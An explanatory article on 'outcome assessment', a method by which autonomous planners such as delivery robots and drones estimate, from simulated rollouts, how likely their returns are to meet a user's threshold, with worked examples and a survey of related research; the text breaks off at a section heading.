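# Outcome assessment: measuring a planner's self-confidence from its predicted returns

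## What outcome assessment measures and where it came from

Outcome assessment is a method that an autonomous planner, such as the software that steers a delivery robot or a drone, uses before a task begins to estimate how good the results are likely to be by the user's standard. The planner simulates the task many times, adds up the rewards in each simulated attempt, and compares the spread of totals with the lowest total the user would accept. A formula turns that comparison into a number called the outcome score, which runs from −1 (every predicted total is too low) to +1 (every predicted total is acceptable). Engineers at the University of Colorado Boulder have developed the method since 2016, mainly for robots that must act under uncertainty.

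The score is meant to help someone decide whether to let an autonomous system attempt a task. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) uses the example throughout of a dispatcher who can let a truck leave or cancel its run, but who knows little about the software that will drive it. People who have watched a colleague do one thing well are fairly good at guessing what else that colleague can do. The same guess works badly for machines, whose failures often look nothing like human ones. A dispatcher who guesses wrong either sends out trucks that should have stayed or holds back trucks that would have completed the run.

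The researchers call this kind of self-assessment "machine self-confidence", meaning a computed estimate of how well a system can reach its assigned goals, given the uncertainty in its knowledge and in its ability to carry out a plan. The term does not imply feeling. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) compares it to the Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for estimating quantities such as position from noisy measurements. The filter outputs the expected size of the error along with each estimate, and engineers can check that figure against real data. Similarly, a planner that works with probabilities already has a model of what may happen next, so it can compute how often its plan will fail according to that model.

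### The delivery truck as a Markov decision process

A truck full of doughnuts has to cross a road network to reach its destination. A motorcycle gang roams the same roads and steals the cargo if it intercepts the truck. The planners discussed here represent such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards.

A state is one situation the planner can distinguish, here the positions of the truck and the gang. The actions are to go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay put. For each state and action, the transition probabilities give the chance of every possible next state. The planner does not control the gang, so when the truck turns left, for example, the gang may come closer or ride off. The rewards are numbers the designer chooses to reflect what they want. The truck receives +1000 for reaching the goal and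 −1000 for being caught, and loses 100 for every step before either happens.

"Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. If the gang gives up after a long chase, the designer must either include the length of the chase in the state or leave that behaviour out of the model. The planner must also have the gang's position at every step. Israelsen and colleagues put sensors along the roads, which provide this if they are reliable and cover the whole network. Otherwise, the planner has only probabilities for where the gang is, and the task becomes a partially observable MDP. Outcome assessment works much the same way there, because it needs only simulated runs.

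Israelsen and colleagues chose the reward values arbitrarily, for illustration, but the ratios between them still affect what the truck does. Ten steps on the road carry the same total penalty as capture, so a planner that maximizes these rewards will accept some danger to save time.

A policy is the rule the planner uses to pick an action in each state. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. For a small road network, the value iteration algorithm can do this exactly by repeatedly updating the estimated value of every state until the estimates settle. Large networks require approximations such as Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible futures from the present state and ignores the parts of the network the truck is unlikely to reach.

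Solvers usually discount the future: they multiply a reward that lies t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a number a little below 1, so that early rewards count for more. Outcome assessment normally drops the discount. It works with the return, written Z, which is the plain sum of the rewards in one attempt at the task:

Z = r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

A truck that takes four steps at −100 each and then receives 1000 for delivering has a return of 1000 − 400 = 600. A solver with a discount factor of γ = 0.95 computes a value of only about 444 for the same trip.

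### From one simulated run to a distribution of returns

A rollout is one simulated attempt at the task from start to finish. The planner takes the action that the policy prescribes for the starting state. A world model then predicts the next state by drawing one at random according to the transition probabilities. The planner records the reward and repeats the process from the new state until the truck arrives or the gang catches it. A second rollout from the same start, under the same policy, may end differently, for example if the gang turns the other way at the first junction.

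The return distribution gives the probability of each possible return when the planner follows a given policy. Running many rollouts gives an approximation of it. In one case, Israelsen and colleagues ran 10,000 rollouts for the truck under an optimal policy. The returns formed two separate humps, one for deliveries and one for captures, and captures were slightly more common.

A much smaller distribution, with invented numbers, is easier to work with by hand. Suppose only three things can happen on a road network.

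| How the run ends | Return | Probability | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery after 4 steps | 1000 − 400 = +600 | 0.5 | +300 |
| Delivery after 8 steps | 1000 − 800 = +200 | 0.2 | +40 |
| Capture after 3 steps | −1000 − 300 = −1300 | 0.3 | −390 |

The truck delivers in 70% of runs, but the mean return is 300 + 40 − 390 = −50. The mean is negative because each capture, though less frequent than a delivery, lowers the return by more than twice as much as the best delivery raises it.

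A dispatcher who sees only the −50 learns very little. No single run ever returns −50, and a completely different truck could have the same mean. If the gang never catches a truck, but it takes 10 steps to reach its goal half the time and 11 steps the other half, its returns are 0 and −100, which also average −50. The solver's own measure of quality, the value function, has the same defect because it is an expected total and so keeps only the average of the distribution. Israelsen and colleagues list what is lost, including the spread of the results, the worst and best cases, and any lopsidedness, most of which a person weighing a risky delivery would want to know.

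The success rate counts only whether deliveries succeed, so it would stay at 70% even if the penalty for each capture were ten times as large or every delivery took twice as long.

*Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) uses an earlier version of the task that subtracts 1 point per step, where the later version subtracts 100. With the smaller penalty, the same three runs would return +996, +992 and −1003. The mean return would be about +396 instead of slightly negative, even though the truck drives the same roads and meets the same outcomes equally often. The sign of a mean return therefore depends heavily on the step penalty the designer chose, and a user cannot decide from the sign alone whether to send the truck.

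### The question the score answers

Outcome assessment requires the user to set a threshold, z*, which is the lowest return they would accept. Before the task starts, it measures how favourable the predicted returns are relative to z*. With z* = 0, both kinds of delivery in the invented example are acceptable and only the captures fall short. A user in a hurry might set z* = 400, in which case the eight-step deliveries fall short too. The return distribution is the same in both cases, but the second user should see a lower score.

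The score is based on the ratio of average gains above the threshold z* to average losses below it, so it reflects both how often returns fall on each side of z* and how far from it they lie. The Colorado group borrowed this ratio from finance, where analysts had used it to rate investment portfolios.

A solver addresses a different question. It looks for the best available policy, which may still be likely to fail. Israelsen and colleagues show this with three road networks of decreasing difficulty, each with an optimal policy. In the hardest, the truck cannot reach its goal without being caught, and the score is −1. In the next, the truck has a few ways out but depends on the gang moving favourably, and the score is still low. The last has several escape routes and several paths to the goal, and the score rises sharply. Planning quality is the same in all three, so the differences in score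 come from the task. The 2018 paper illustrates the distinction with an athlete who plays very well but is so far behind that the game is almost certainly lost. Outcome assessment measures the likely result of the game, and a separate measure covers the athlete's ability.

The assessment begins after the policy is fixed. The score goes to whoever makes decisions about the task, and the planner does not use it to improve its plan. This deliberate separation lets users judge a policy by standards that the solver never optimized, and change those standards without solving the task again.

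### History

The term "machine self-confidence" goes back to a 2015 paper by Hutchins, Cummings and colleagues, *Representing Autonomous Systems' Self-Confidence through Competency Boundaries*. They displayed on-screen indicators meant to warn a supervisor when a system was running into the limits of its perception or decision-making. Experts set the indicators' values by hand. This is workable for one system with a short list of foreseeable situations, but for a truck that may face any road network, starting point and gang, someone would have to assign a value to every combination in advance.

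Matthew Aitken's 2016 master's thesis at Colorado replaced the expert's judgement with a calculation. McGinley and Ahmed, in *Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making*, credit the thesis with the ratio of gains to losses and with the step that maps it onto a bounded scale, and they describe the result as an "expected margin of success". Aitken and four colleagues also presented the wider scheme at a robotics workshop that year. The method was attractive because it needed little extra, since a planner that has solved an MDP already has a policy and a model and only has to simulate the policy in the model. Among others working on the problem at the time, Kuter and Miller rated a plan by searching for things that could upset it and checking whether the planner could repair the damage. Their method relied on a fixed body of knowledge about the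 task, so it suited only environments that designers already understood well.

Starting in 2018, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues built on Aitken's score in a series of papers. Israelsen and colleagues also used the simulated return distribution to compare the returns of a quick approximate solver with those of a trusted one. They developed this further in a 2019 conference paper, *Machine Self-confidence in Autonomous Systems via Meta-analysis of Decision Processes*. The outcome score appears as x_O in these earlier papers and as I_O in the later ones.

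The next real change to outcome assessment came in January 2022, when *Generalizing Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2022) applied it to a surveillance drone. Until then, the score had needed a hand-specified model and an outcome measured in reward. The drone's model was a neural network trained on data, and the new version of the score, generalized outcome assessment (GOA), could rate outcomes that mattered to the mission without first converting them into reward. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) gave a longer treatment in February 2025.

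The 63-page *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* gives the fullest account of the original score. It adds much of the justification that the short papers had no room for, especially the argument against relying on the value function. The journal version, in ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction, is dated August 2025.

### What the score takes for granted

Aitken and the later researchers designed the outcome score as one of five factors of self-confidence, and it is based on the assumption that the model, the policy and the interpretation of the user's wishes are sound. The other four factors cover whether the system has understood the user, whether its model fits the world, whether its solver is good enough for the task, and what its past experience suggests. Aitken's calculation sets all four to their maximum. For the truck, this means assuming that the gang moves with the probabilities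 in the model, the solver has found the optimal policy, the rewards express what the dispatcher wants, and the planner has encountered the task before.

The assumptions are this generous because the factors interact, and holding four of them fixed makes it possible to study the fifth. Under these conditions, a low score can only mean that the task is hard by the user's standard. Outside them, a low score has several possible explanations, and a high score may be wrong. The dependence is mostly one-way, since an outcome score is only as trustworthy as the policy and the model behind it, but a poor score is not evidence that either is flawed.

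How much this matters in practice depends on whether anything else checks the assumptions. Israelsen and colleagues show how to compute two of the five factors, outcome assessment and solver quality. For the other three they offer ideas, some fairly concrete, such as statistical tests of the model against records of earlier runs. Those tests wouldn't be possible for a truck about to make its first delivery on a new road network, because it has no earlier runs there.

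## Choosing the outcome and the acceptable threshold

Before the planner runs any rollouts, someone has to choose which quantity to assess and the worst acceptable value for it. For the delivery truck, the obvious quantity is the return, because the planner already computes it. Any other measurement of a run also works if the user can rank its values from worse to better. Israelsen and colleagues suggest the time to delivery, the number of times the gang intercepts the truck, the number of damaged doughnuts, and how courteously the truck drives.

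A rollout records every state, so one batch can supply several outcomes. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, used a simulated robot arm that pushes a ball to a target. They forecast 100 runs from the same starting position and measured how long the ball took to arrive, how long a joint of the arm was stuck, when the arm first touched the ball, and the ball's top speed. They could use the distribution of each outcome to answer a user's question. For example, the ball had an 83% chance of reaching the target within 15 seconds and a 4% chance of going faster than 0.8 metres per second. The thresholds came from the questions, and neither answer needed a new simulation.

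When the outcome is completion within a time limit, the definition needs to specify which time counts. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) assessed whether a ground robot would reach its goal within 60 seconds. They counted only the time it spent driving, not the time it spent assessing itself, which made runs with few and many assessments easier to compare. In their simulations, one outcome assessment took about 46 seconds on average. The definition suited the experiment, but a robot that met the limit could still arrive minutes late for a person waiting at the goal.

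### Why the planner's own value function will not do

Israelsen and colleagues reject the simplest test, which would be to set a minimum for the planner's value function, V(s), in every state s and trust the planner if V(s) is at least that high everywhere. One reason is the work of choosing a minimum for every state, including many that the truck will almost certainly never enter.

The value function is also only an average. Ignoring the discount, it is the same for the two trucks from the previous section with a mean return of −50. We can treat them as two policies for one truck. The bold policy delivers in four or eight steps but loses the cargo in 30% of runs, while the cautious policy always delivers, in ten or eleven steps.

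The mean also combines gains and losses into one total. Suppose a new shortcut turns every eight-step delivery under the bold policy into a four-step one. The mean rises from −50 to +30, so the truck now passes a test that requires a mean of at least 0, although the gang catches it as often as before.

Finally, many reward functions produce the same behaviour. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, the best policy stays the same but V grows tenfold, so a minimum of 400 that was once demanding becomes easy to meet. Israelsen and colleagues say the same of adding a constant to every reward, but this may not hold in the truck's task, where runs differ in length. A bonus of 100 for each step on the road would cancel the step penalty and remove most of the reason to hurry.

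In practice, designers adjust the rewards until the truck behaves as they want, and the size of the numbers means little to a dispatcher. A threshold on the return partly shares this weakness, since anyone who rescales the rewards must also rescale z*.

### The meta-utility

Israelsen and colleagues therefore judge results with a meta-utility, M(O, O_des), which is separate from the planner's objective. It rates the gap between O, the outcomes that the planner predicts under a fixed policy, and O_des, the outcomes that the evaluator wants. The evaluator is whoever judges whether the system is fit for the task. The outcome score is one example of a meta-utility.

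A solver has to maximize V in a reasonable time, which limits the form V can take. M has no such limit, because the evaluator applies it to a policy that already exists. An evaluator who cares about damaged doughnuts can include them in M even if the designer left them out of the rewards.

This freedom comes with two conditions. Ideally, M should rank policies in the same order as V. For any two policies i and j:

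V_i ≥ V_j if and only if M_i ≥ M_j

A designer can test the ranking condition by deliberately worsening the policy of a planner known to be good and checking that M falls. The other condition is that M should match how people judge uncertain results. Setting M equal to V would trivially satisfy the first condition but not the second, because people rarely judge a gamble by its average. According to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory, people compare results with a reference point and give losses more weight than gains. The threshold z* serves as that reference point.

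Taken literally, the ranking condition would prevent evaluators from applying their own preferences, because M would always have to agree with V. The outcome score does not meet this condition. With z* = 0, the bold policy scores −0.07 and the cautious one −1, even though their mean returns are equal. The condition is more useful for catching gross errors in M than as a strict rule.

### One threshold or two

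In the truck's task, a delivery after n steps has a return of 1000 − 100n, which is at least 0 if n is 10 or less. A capture always gives −1000 or lower. Setting z* = 0 therefore means the truck must deliver within ten steps without being caught.

In their 2018 paper, Israelsen and colleagues describe the threshold, z*, as the longest time the user would accept for reaching the exit. The task in that paper has a penalty of 1 point per step, so z* = 0 would allow 1,000 steps and a ten-step limit would require z* = 990.

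The same runs are acceptable in both versions, but the failures are weighted differently. When the penalty per step is 100, a delivery one step late falls short of the threshold by 100, and a capture after three steps falls short by 1,300, or 13 times as much. When the penalty is 1, the shortfalls are 1 and 1,993. A user who sets a deadline therefore decides only which runs are good enough. How much worse a capture is than a slight delay still depends on the designer's rewards.

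The general form of the meta-utility has two thresholds, the minimum acceptable gain g⁺ and the maximum acceptable loss l⁻. Returns above g⁺ count as gains, returns below l⁻ count as losses, and anything in between counts as neither. If g⁺ = 400 and l⁻ = −500, a four-step delivery with a return of 600 is a gain of 200, and a capture after three steps is a loss of 800. An eight-step delivery with a return of 200 has no effect, whereas with a single threshold of 400 it would be a loss of 200.

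Separate thresholds for gains and losses suit a dispatcher who values speed and fears captures but doesn't mind a slow delivery. But the second threshold also has to be justified, and outcomes between the two count as neither gains nor losses. If a truck always delivered in eight steps, which falls between the thresholds, the ratio behind the score would be zero divided by zero. Israelsen and colleagues set both thresholds to the same value, z*, for simplicity.

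Guyer and Dietterich (2022), in *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?*, also use two bounds, but in their method the good results lie between them. The user names a target interval for the total reward at a fixed time, and the system estimates the probability of finishing inside it. This suits quantities that can be too high as well as too low. The user also sets a minimum for that probability, such as 99%, and the system must raise an alert if its estimate falls lower. Guyer and Dietterich call this an "autonomy contract". One of their test cases is controlling an invasive species, where an early alert would give a conservation manager time to ask for a larger budget.

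### Where the threshold comes from

A deadline is usually the easiest threshold to defend because it exists independently of the planner and anyone can check afterwards whether the robot met it.

Safety limits come from engineering or law. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, simulated a robot that carries supplies across ground with craters. Each crater the robot drives over damages it, and after enough craters it breaks down and the delivery fails. The acceptable number of craters depends on what the vehicle can withstand, so a user's being in a hurry doesn't justify raising it.

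A third possible threshold is the result of a baseline policy, such as the planner already in service. Israelsen and colleagues do something similar when they compare a solver with a trusted one. This works well for deciding whether to replace an old planner, but can mislead a dispatcher deciding whether to send the truck at all. The 2018 paper concedes that a reference solver may be "abysmal" and will probably do very badly on some tasks. If the baseline truck loses its cargo on nearly every run and averages −1200, a new truck that averages −1100 gets a positive score.

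The remaining source is the user's stated preference. Israelsen and Ahmed give the example of a user who accepts any total reward above zero. But few dispatchers think in reward points, and the designer may have chosen zero only because it looked natural. It is safer to ask how many steps a delivery may take and convert the answer into a return. The questions about the robot arm needed no conversion because they were already in seconds and metres per second.

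Who should set the threshold depends on who bears the consequences. Israelsen and colleagues name the individual user, company policy, design standards and professional or legal bodies as possible sources. For the doughnut run, they list the dispatcher, the bakery's owner, a systems engineer and a city official among the possible evaluators. The dispatcher may care most about punctuality, and the official about complaints and police tickets. It would be sensible to let the dispatcher set the deadline and have people who gain nothing from a quick delivery set the limits on harm. Israelsen and colleagues admit that finding evaluators with enough knowledge and objectivity could be "a major undertaking".

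### Fixing the threshold in advance

The evaluator should set the threshold before seeing the predictions, because someone who already knows the distribution can pick a threshold that gives the score they want. With the same truck and the same gang, the bold policy can score anywhere from −1 to +1 depending on the threshold. At z* = 0 it scores −0.07, which gives a dispatcher little reason to send the truck. If the dispatcher then decides that −500 is acceptable, the score rises to +0.48. At z* = −1300 even the captures count as acceptable, and the score is +1. A rival who wants to cancel the run can set z* = 600 and get −1.

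These people need not be dishonest. A dispatcher under pressure to deliver, for example, may sincerely come to feel that the original standard was too strict. Israelsen and colleagues consider an external standard a partial protection against false confidence because it keeps the criteria for success fixed.

In both papers by Conlon and colleagues, the algorithm receives its thresholds before the first simulated run. When the robot meets something unexpected, such as a wall across its path, the algorithm simulates the rest of the task again and applies the same thresholds to the new predictions. A drop in confidence then reflects what the robot has found rather than a change in the thresholds.

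A user may still have good reasons to change a threshold, for example if the customer agrees to a later delivery. It then helps to record the old threshold and its score beside the new ones. Another safeguard is to compute the score for a range of thresholds, so that nobody can show only the most flattering score.

### Goals that a combined reward hides

Fixing z* in advance does not help if the outcome leaves out something the user cares about. The truck has two goals, to arrive quickly and to avoid the gang, and the return combines them in one number. Israelsen and colleagues point out that a truck that evades the gang for a long time incurs a penalty at every step. This pushes the best policy towards riskier routes, and they conclude that the score measures only how well the truck reaches its goal quickly. Their conclusion is slightly too strong, since captures still lower the score, but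 the bold and cautious policies show how serious the problem can be.

| | Bold policy | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | −50 | −50 |
| Outcome score at z* = 0 | −0.07 | −1 |
| Runs without capture | 70% | 100% |
| Deliveries within ten steps | 70% | 50% |

The cautious truck never loses its cargo but still gets the worst possible score. Its ten-step deliveries exactly meet the threshold, so they add nothing to the average gain, and its eleven-step deliveries all count as losses. A dispatcher who saw only the two scores would prefer the other truck, which loses its doughnuts in three runs out of ten.

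Removing the step penalty would not solve this. Every delivery would then return +1000 and every capture −1000, so z* = 0 would account for evasion but not time. A solver might also find a different policy under the new rewards, in which case the score would no longer describe the truck the dispatcher is about to send.

A better remedy is to leave the rewards unchanged and score each outcome separately, with its own threshold. The algorithm in the 2023 paper by Conlon and colleagues accepts one threshold for each outcome, so a user can set a maximum number of craters hit and a minimum number of packages delivered. Separate outcomes also protect against a problem that Israelsen and colleagues describe. If the standard consists only of rewards, the planner's reward function may happen to favour it, and the planner can then do well by the standard without being competent at the task. If the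 user wants a single number, the evaluator can rank combinations of outcomes from worst to best, as generalized outcome assessment does.

Separate scores do not show whether the same runs fail on several counts. If 70% of runs avoid capture and 70% stay within a fuel limit, the share that does both could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Each run contains both results, so the planner can count the runs that meet both conditions, but someone has to specify that combination.

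## Predicting the distribution of returns

Once the outcome and threshold are fixed, the planner needs a distribution of predicted returns to compare with the threshold. It usually estimates this distribution from rollouts, but it can calculate it exactly in small tasks, and some learning methods produce it without simulation.

### Running the rollouts

The planner runs N rollouts from the same start state, using the same policy and world model. This gives a sample of N returns, Z₁ to Z_N.

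If the starting state is uncertain, the planner can draw a new one for each rollout. Conlon and colleagues did this for their surveillance drone, starting every simulated flight with a random orientation and speed. The sampled returns then describe flights across that range of starting conditions rather than one particular flight.

The prediction has to use the policy the truck will actually follow, including its flaws. On the easiest of their three road networks, Israelsen and colleagues also simulated a truck whose solver had stopped too early. All its returns were negative and it scored −1. The prediction was right for that truck, but a dispatcher who saw only the score could easily have blamed the roads instead of the solver.

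If the sensors along the roads are unreliable, each rollout has to simulate them too. The world model samples the gang's true position and a sensor reading, the planner uses the reading to update its estimate of the position, and the policy acts on that estimate. If a rollout gives the policy the true position instead, it predicts the return for a truck with perfect sensors.

The update can also be random. Many planners store the estimate as a random sample of possible positions (a particle filter), so the same readings can produce different estimates and different returns. *Simplified Risk-aware Decision Making with Belief-dependent Rewards in Partially Observable Domains* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2023) includes this variation in the return distribution, whereas earlier planners treated the update as deterministic. It also allows less demanding calculations of lower and upper limits on the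 return, which hold with at least a chosen probability.

The computation needed for a batch grows with N × T_max, where T_max is the maximum number of steps in a run. Israelsen and colleagues expect that this will typically be less than the computation needed to find the policy. That is plausible for the truck, whose policy is a finished table. But some planners work out each action only when they need it, so they have to plan again at every simulated step. If such a planner compares 100 sequences of ten actions each time, a step takes about 1,000 predictions instead of one.

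Detailed physics simulators are also slow. In the drone study, Conlon and colleagues needed 46.7 seconds on a laptop to simulate 25 one-minute flights and about half a millisecond to analyse them.

### How many rollouts are enough

The score depends on two averages. The upper partial moment (UPM) is the average gain above z*, counting runs below z* as zero. The lower partial moment (LPM) is the average shortfall below z*, counting runs above it as zero. The planner estimates the UPM from its sample as

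UPM ≈ (1/N) × Σ max(Zᵢ − z*, 0)

and the LPM in the same way from max(z* − Zᵢ, 0). The standard error of either estimate is σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the gains or shortfalls across runs, zeros included.

The bold policy from the earlier sections returns +600 in 50% of runs, +200 in 20% and −1300 in 30%. With z* = 0, its UPM is 340, with σ = 269, and its LPM is 390, with σ = 596. The LPM is harder to estimate because it depends on fewer, larger values. The score's true value is −0.07, and a standard approximation can be used to calculate the error in its estimate from the errors in the UPM and LPM.

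| Rollouts | Standard error of UPM | Standard error of LPM | 95% margin on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 54 | 119 | ±0.43 |
| 100 | 27 | 60 | ±0.22 |
| 1,000 | 8.5 | 19 | ±0.07 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 6.0 | ±0.02 |

Even 1,000 rollouts are barely enough to tell whether this score is negative. Estimating it to within ±0.05 takes about 1,900 rollouts, and estimating the LPM to within 5% takes about 3,600. The drone study used 25 flights for each wind condition. Its outcomes had a different spread from the truck's, so the truck's margins do not apply exactly, but 25 flights are enough only for coarse distinctions. At the same speed, 1,900 flights would take about an hour.

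The planner has to estimate σ from a trial batch. If that batch contains no captures, the estimated σ of the shortfalls is zero, and the formula wrongly implies that no more rollouts are needed. The 1/√N rule also requires a finite variance, which some heavy-tailed return distributions lack.

### Exact calculation in small tasks

A planner with a complete table of transition probabilities can avoid sampling error. It tracks p_t(s, g), the probability that after t steps the truck is still on the road in state s with a running total of g. One more step gives

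p_{t+1}(s′, g′) = Σ p_t(s, g) × P(s′ | s, π(s))

where π(s) is the action the policy picks in s, and the sum covers every pair (s, g) for which g plus the reward for the step equals g′. Whenever a run ends, the planner moves its probability to the final distribution.

Suppose a delivery takes four steps and the gang has a 10% chance of catching the truck at each one. The truck delivers with probability 0.9⁴ = 65.6%, for a return of +600. The gang catches it at the first, second, third or fourth step with probabilities of 10%, 9%, 8.1% and 7.3%, for returns of −1100, −1200, −1300 and −1400.

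Calculating the return distribution takes little compute for the doughnut truck, because a truck still on the road after t steps always has a total of −100t. A network with 50 junctions has 2,500 combinations of truck and gang positions. If each can lead to three others, 100 steps take 750,000 multiplications, comparable to 10,000 rollouts of 75 steps. Value iteration needs the same table, so a planner that can use it can usually calculate the return distribution too.

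The method fails when the number of states grows too large. If the gang splits into four riders who move separately, the same 50 junctions give more than 312 million combinations. Rollouts scale better because their sampling error depends on N and σ, not on the number of states.

### Learned world models

A rollout only requires a way to produce a plausible next state, so a neural network trained on recorded runs can replace the hand-written table. In their 2022 work on the ball-pushing robot arm, Acharya and colleagues trained a recurrent variational autoencoder (VAE) on runs with random actions, so that it would not be tied to one task or policy. At each step, the network combines random numbers with the current state, the action and a memory of earlier steps to produce the next state. Different random numbers lead to different futures, and the distribution of those futures need not be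 a bell curve.

Only the starting state comes from the real task. The VAE predicts every later state, and a planner chooses the actions using a separate deterministic network.

Acharya and colleagues compared the VAE with two simpler models. A deterministic recurrent network has a memory but always predicts the same future, so it can only forecast certain success or certain failure. A "probabilistic MLP" has no memory and draws each next state from a bell curve. All three forecast success on CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, and on Pusher, the arm with the ball. In the noisy versions, the experimenters added random noise to the actions, up to 20% of their range. In another version of Pusher, the arm's strength varied between 50% and 100%, which the models could not observe.

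The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better and a constant forecast of 50% gets 0.25. Each task had 1,000 test cases.

| Task | Recurrent VAE | Probabilistic MLP | Deterministic network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, no noise | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.139 |
| CartPole, noisy | 0.175 | 0.313 | 0.485 |
| Pusher, no noise | 0.084 | 0.246 | 0.139 |
| Pusher, noisy | 0.119 | 0.140 | 0.206 |
| Pusher, hidden arm strength | 0.060 | 0.211 | 0.141 |

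The VAE did best in every row, but its lead on CartPole without noise was tiny. Its lead was much larger when the arm's strength was hidden, a case where memory helps. A weak arm moves the ball less in the first few steps, and a model with memory can use this to predict that later pushes will be weak too. The memoryless model treats each weak push as independent random variation. All of these tests were in simulation, so they do not show how well the network would work with a real arm.

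### Learning the return distribution directly

Distributional reinforcement learning skips the simulated states and trains a model to output the probabilities of different returns. Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos gave the approach its modern form in 2017. It relies on the fact that, under a fixed policy, the return from state s has the same distribution as

r + γ × Z(s′)

where r is the reward for the next step and s′ is the random state that follows. Suppose the truck loses 100 on its next step and then reaches, with equal probability, a state from which it always collects 700 or one from which it always collects −1200. Its return is then +600 or −1300, each with a probability of 50%. An ordinary value function would store only the average, −350.

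After training, a planner can predict the distribution of returns from any state almost instantly. But the model predicts only the quantity it was trained on. A user who asks about time or damaged doughnuts needs another model, whereas a stored rollout can record both. These systems also usually learn discounted returns, which do not match a threshold set on the undiscounted total.

Errors at the edges of the distribution also affect the score. Bellemare and colleagues' original method spread the probability over 51 fixed values. If the lowest value available for the bold truck were −1000, every capture would count as −1000 instead of −1300, and the score would rise from −0.07 to +0.06. It makes sense to compare a learned distribution with a batch of rollouts from the same start before relying on it.

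### Chance in the task and ignorance about the model

The gang may turn left or right at a junction, and no amount of data will remove that uncertainty. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, or chance. Epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance, comes from not knowing the right model, and more data can reduce it.

Suppose the designer has records of ten trips, three of which ended in capture, and builds a model with a 30% capture rate. Ten trips are so few that, if all rates were considered equally likely beforehand, a 90% interval for the true rate would run from about 14% to 56%. A million rollouts in the fitted model would still give 30%, with a tiny standard error, because the standard error reflects only sampling from the model and does not include any difference between the model and the real road.

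To account for its ignorance, the planner can draw several plausible models, run a batch in each and compare the results. If capture rates of 15%, 30% and 45% are equally plausible, and the mix of fast and slow deliveries is the same as before, the scores are +0.36, −0.07 and −0.37.

If the planner pools all these rollouts, the capture rate is 30% and the score is −0.07 again. Pooling is reasonable for a single delivery, but it hides the disagreement between the models. That disagreement matters for a dispatcher who sends ten trucks, because good and bad luck partly cancel across ten runs, while a wrong capture rate affects all of them. The planner should therefore keep each model's score as well as the pooled score.

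Each rollout also has to use one model from start to finish. Suppose the chance of capture per step is either 0% or 20%, with equal probability, and a delivery takes four steps. The truck delivers in 100% of runs under the first model and 41% under the second, which averages to 70.5%. If the planner instead resamples the model at every step, the chance of capture is effectively 10% per step and the predicted delivery rate drops to 65.6%. This is wrong because the chance of capture is unknown but fixed, and resampling treats it as if it could change at every step.

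### Ensembles of learned models

The usual way to get several plausible models with neural networks is to use an ensemble, a set of networks trained separately for the same job. Their forecasts tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ more in unfamiliar situations, so the amount of disagreement gives a rough measure of uncertainty from lack of data. But networks with the same design and training data can also make the same mistake, so agreement doesn't guarantee that their forecasts are correct.

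*Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2022) uses an ensemble of recurrent VAEs on Pusher. It measures total uncertainty as the entropy, in bits, of the combined forecast. It attributes the average entropy of the individual forecasts to chance and the remainder to ignorance.

Without noise and from familiar starting positions, uncertainty due to chance was 0.129 bits, uncertainty due to ignorance was 0.376 bits, and the forecast probability of success was 99.6%. Noise raised the two uncertainties to 0.286 and 0.508 bits and lowered the forecast to 75.2%. Uncertainty due to ignorance was highest from starting positions outside the training data, at 0.690 bits, but the forecast there was 84.3%. A user who saw only the forecasts would therefore have trusted the unfamiliar starts more than the noisy ones. The paper doesn't report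 actual success rates alongside these forecasts, so it is unclear whether 84.3% was too high.

Uncertainty measured in bits is also a poor guide to how much the score could change. For the truck's three capture rates, the same calculation attributes 0.83 bits to chance and only 0.05 to ignorance, even though the choice of model changes the score from +0.36 to −0.37.

Adding the disagreement within an ensemble to a generative network's forecast can also count some of the ignorance twice, because a generative network trained on little data may learn its own errors as if they were randomness in the task. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023), in *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, tried to prevent this with a "residual VAE". They first trained an ensemble of recurrent networks. For each training run, they picked one network at random and subtracted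 its forecast from what happened. They then trained a VAE to learn the distribution of these differences. To make the final forecast, they added a difference sampled from the VAE to the forecast of a randomly chosen network.

The separation is imperfect because each difference still contains the chosen network's error. In effect, the VAE partly corrects the ensemble. According to the paper, the VAE also introduces some ignorance of its own.

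One test was to predict whether the arm would get the ball to its target in time, and the other was to predict whether a simulated drone with a hidden payload mass would reach a location in time. Each test used 250 cases. To increase ignorance, the experimenters cut the training data, by a factor of ten for Pusher. The "full VAE" is the earlier design, without the ensemble. The table again shows Brier scores.

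| Task | Residual VAE | Full VAE | Probabilistic MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher, more data | 0.072 | 0.391 | 0.416 |
| Pusher, less data | 0.061 | 0.439 | 0.539 |
| Drone, more data | 0.190 | 0.272 | 0.712 |
| Drone, less data | 0.245 | 0.327 | 0.782 |

The residual VAE scored best in every comparison, but for the drone with less data it scored about the same as a constant forecast of 50%. The size of its lead on Pusher is also hard to interpret. The full VAE scored 0.391 there, but the same design scored 0.119 on the noisy Pusher in the earlier study. The two studies set up the task differently, and the newer method's advantage may depend on that setup. Cutting the training data is a milder test than starting the arm in a position it has never been in.

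### Errors over long runs

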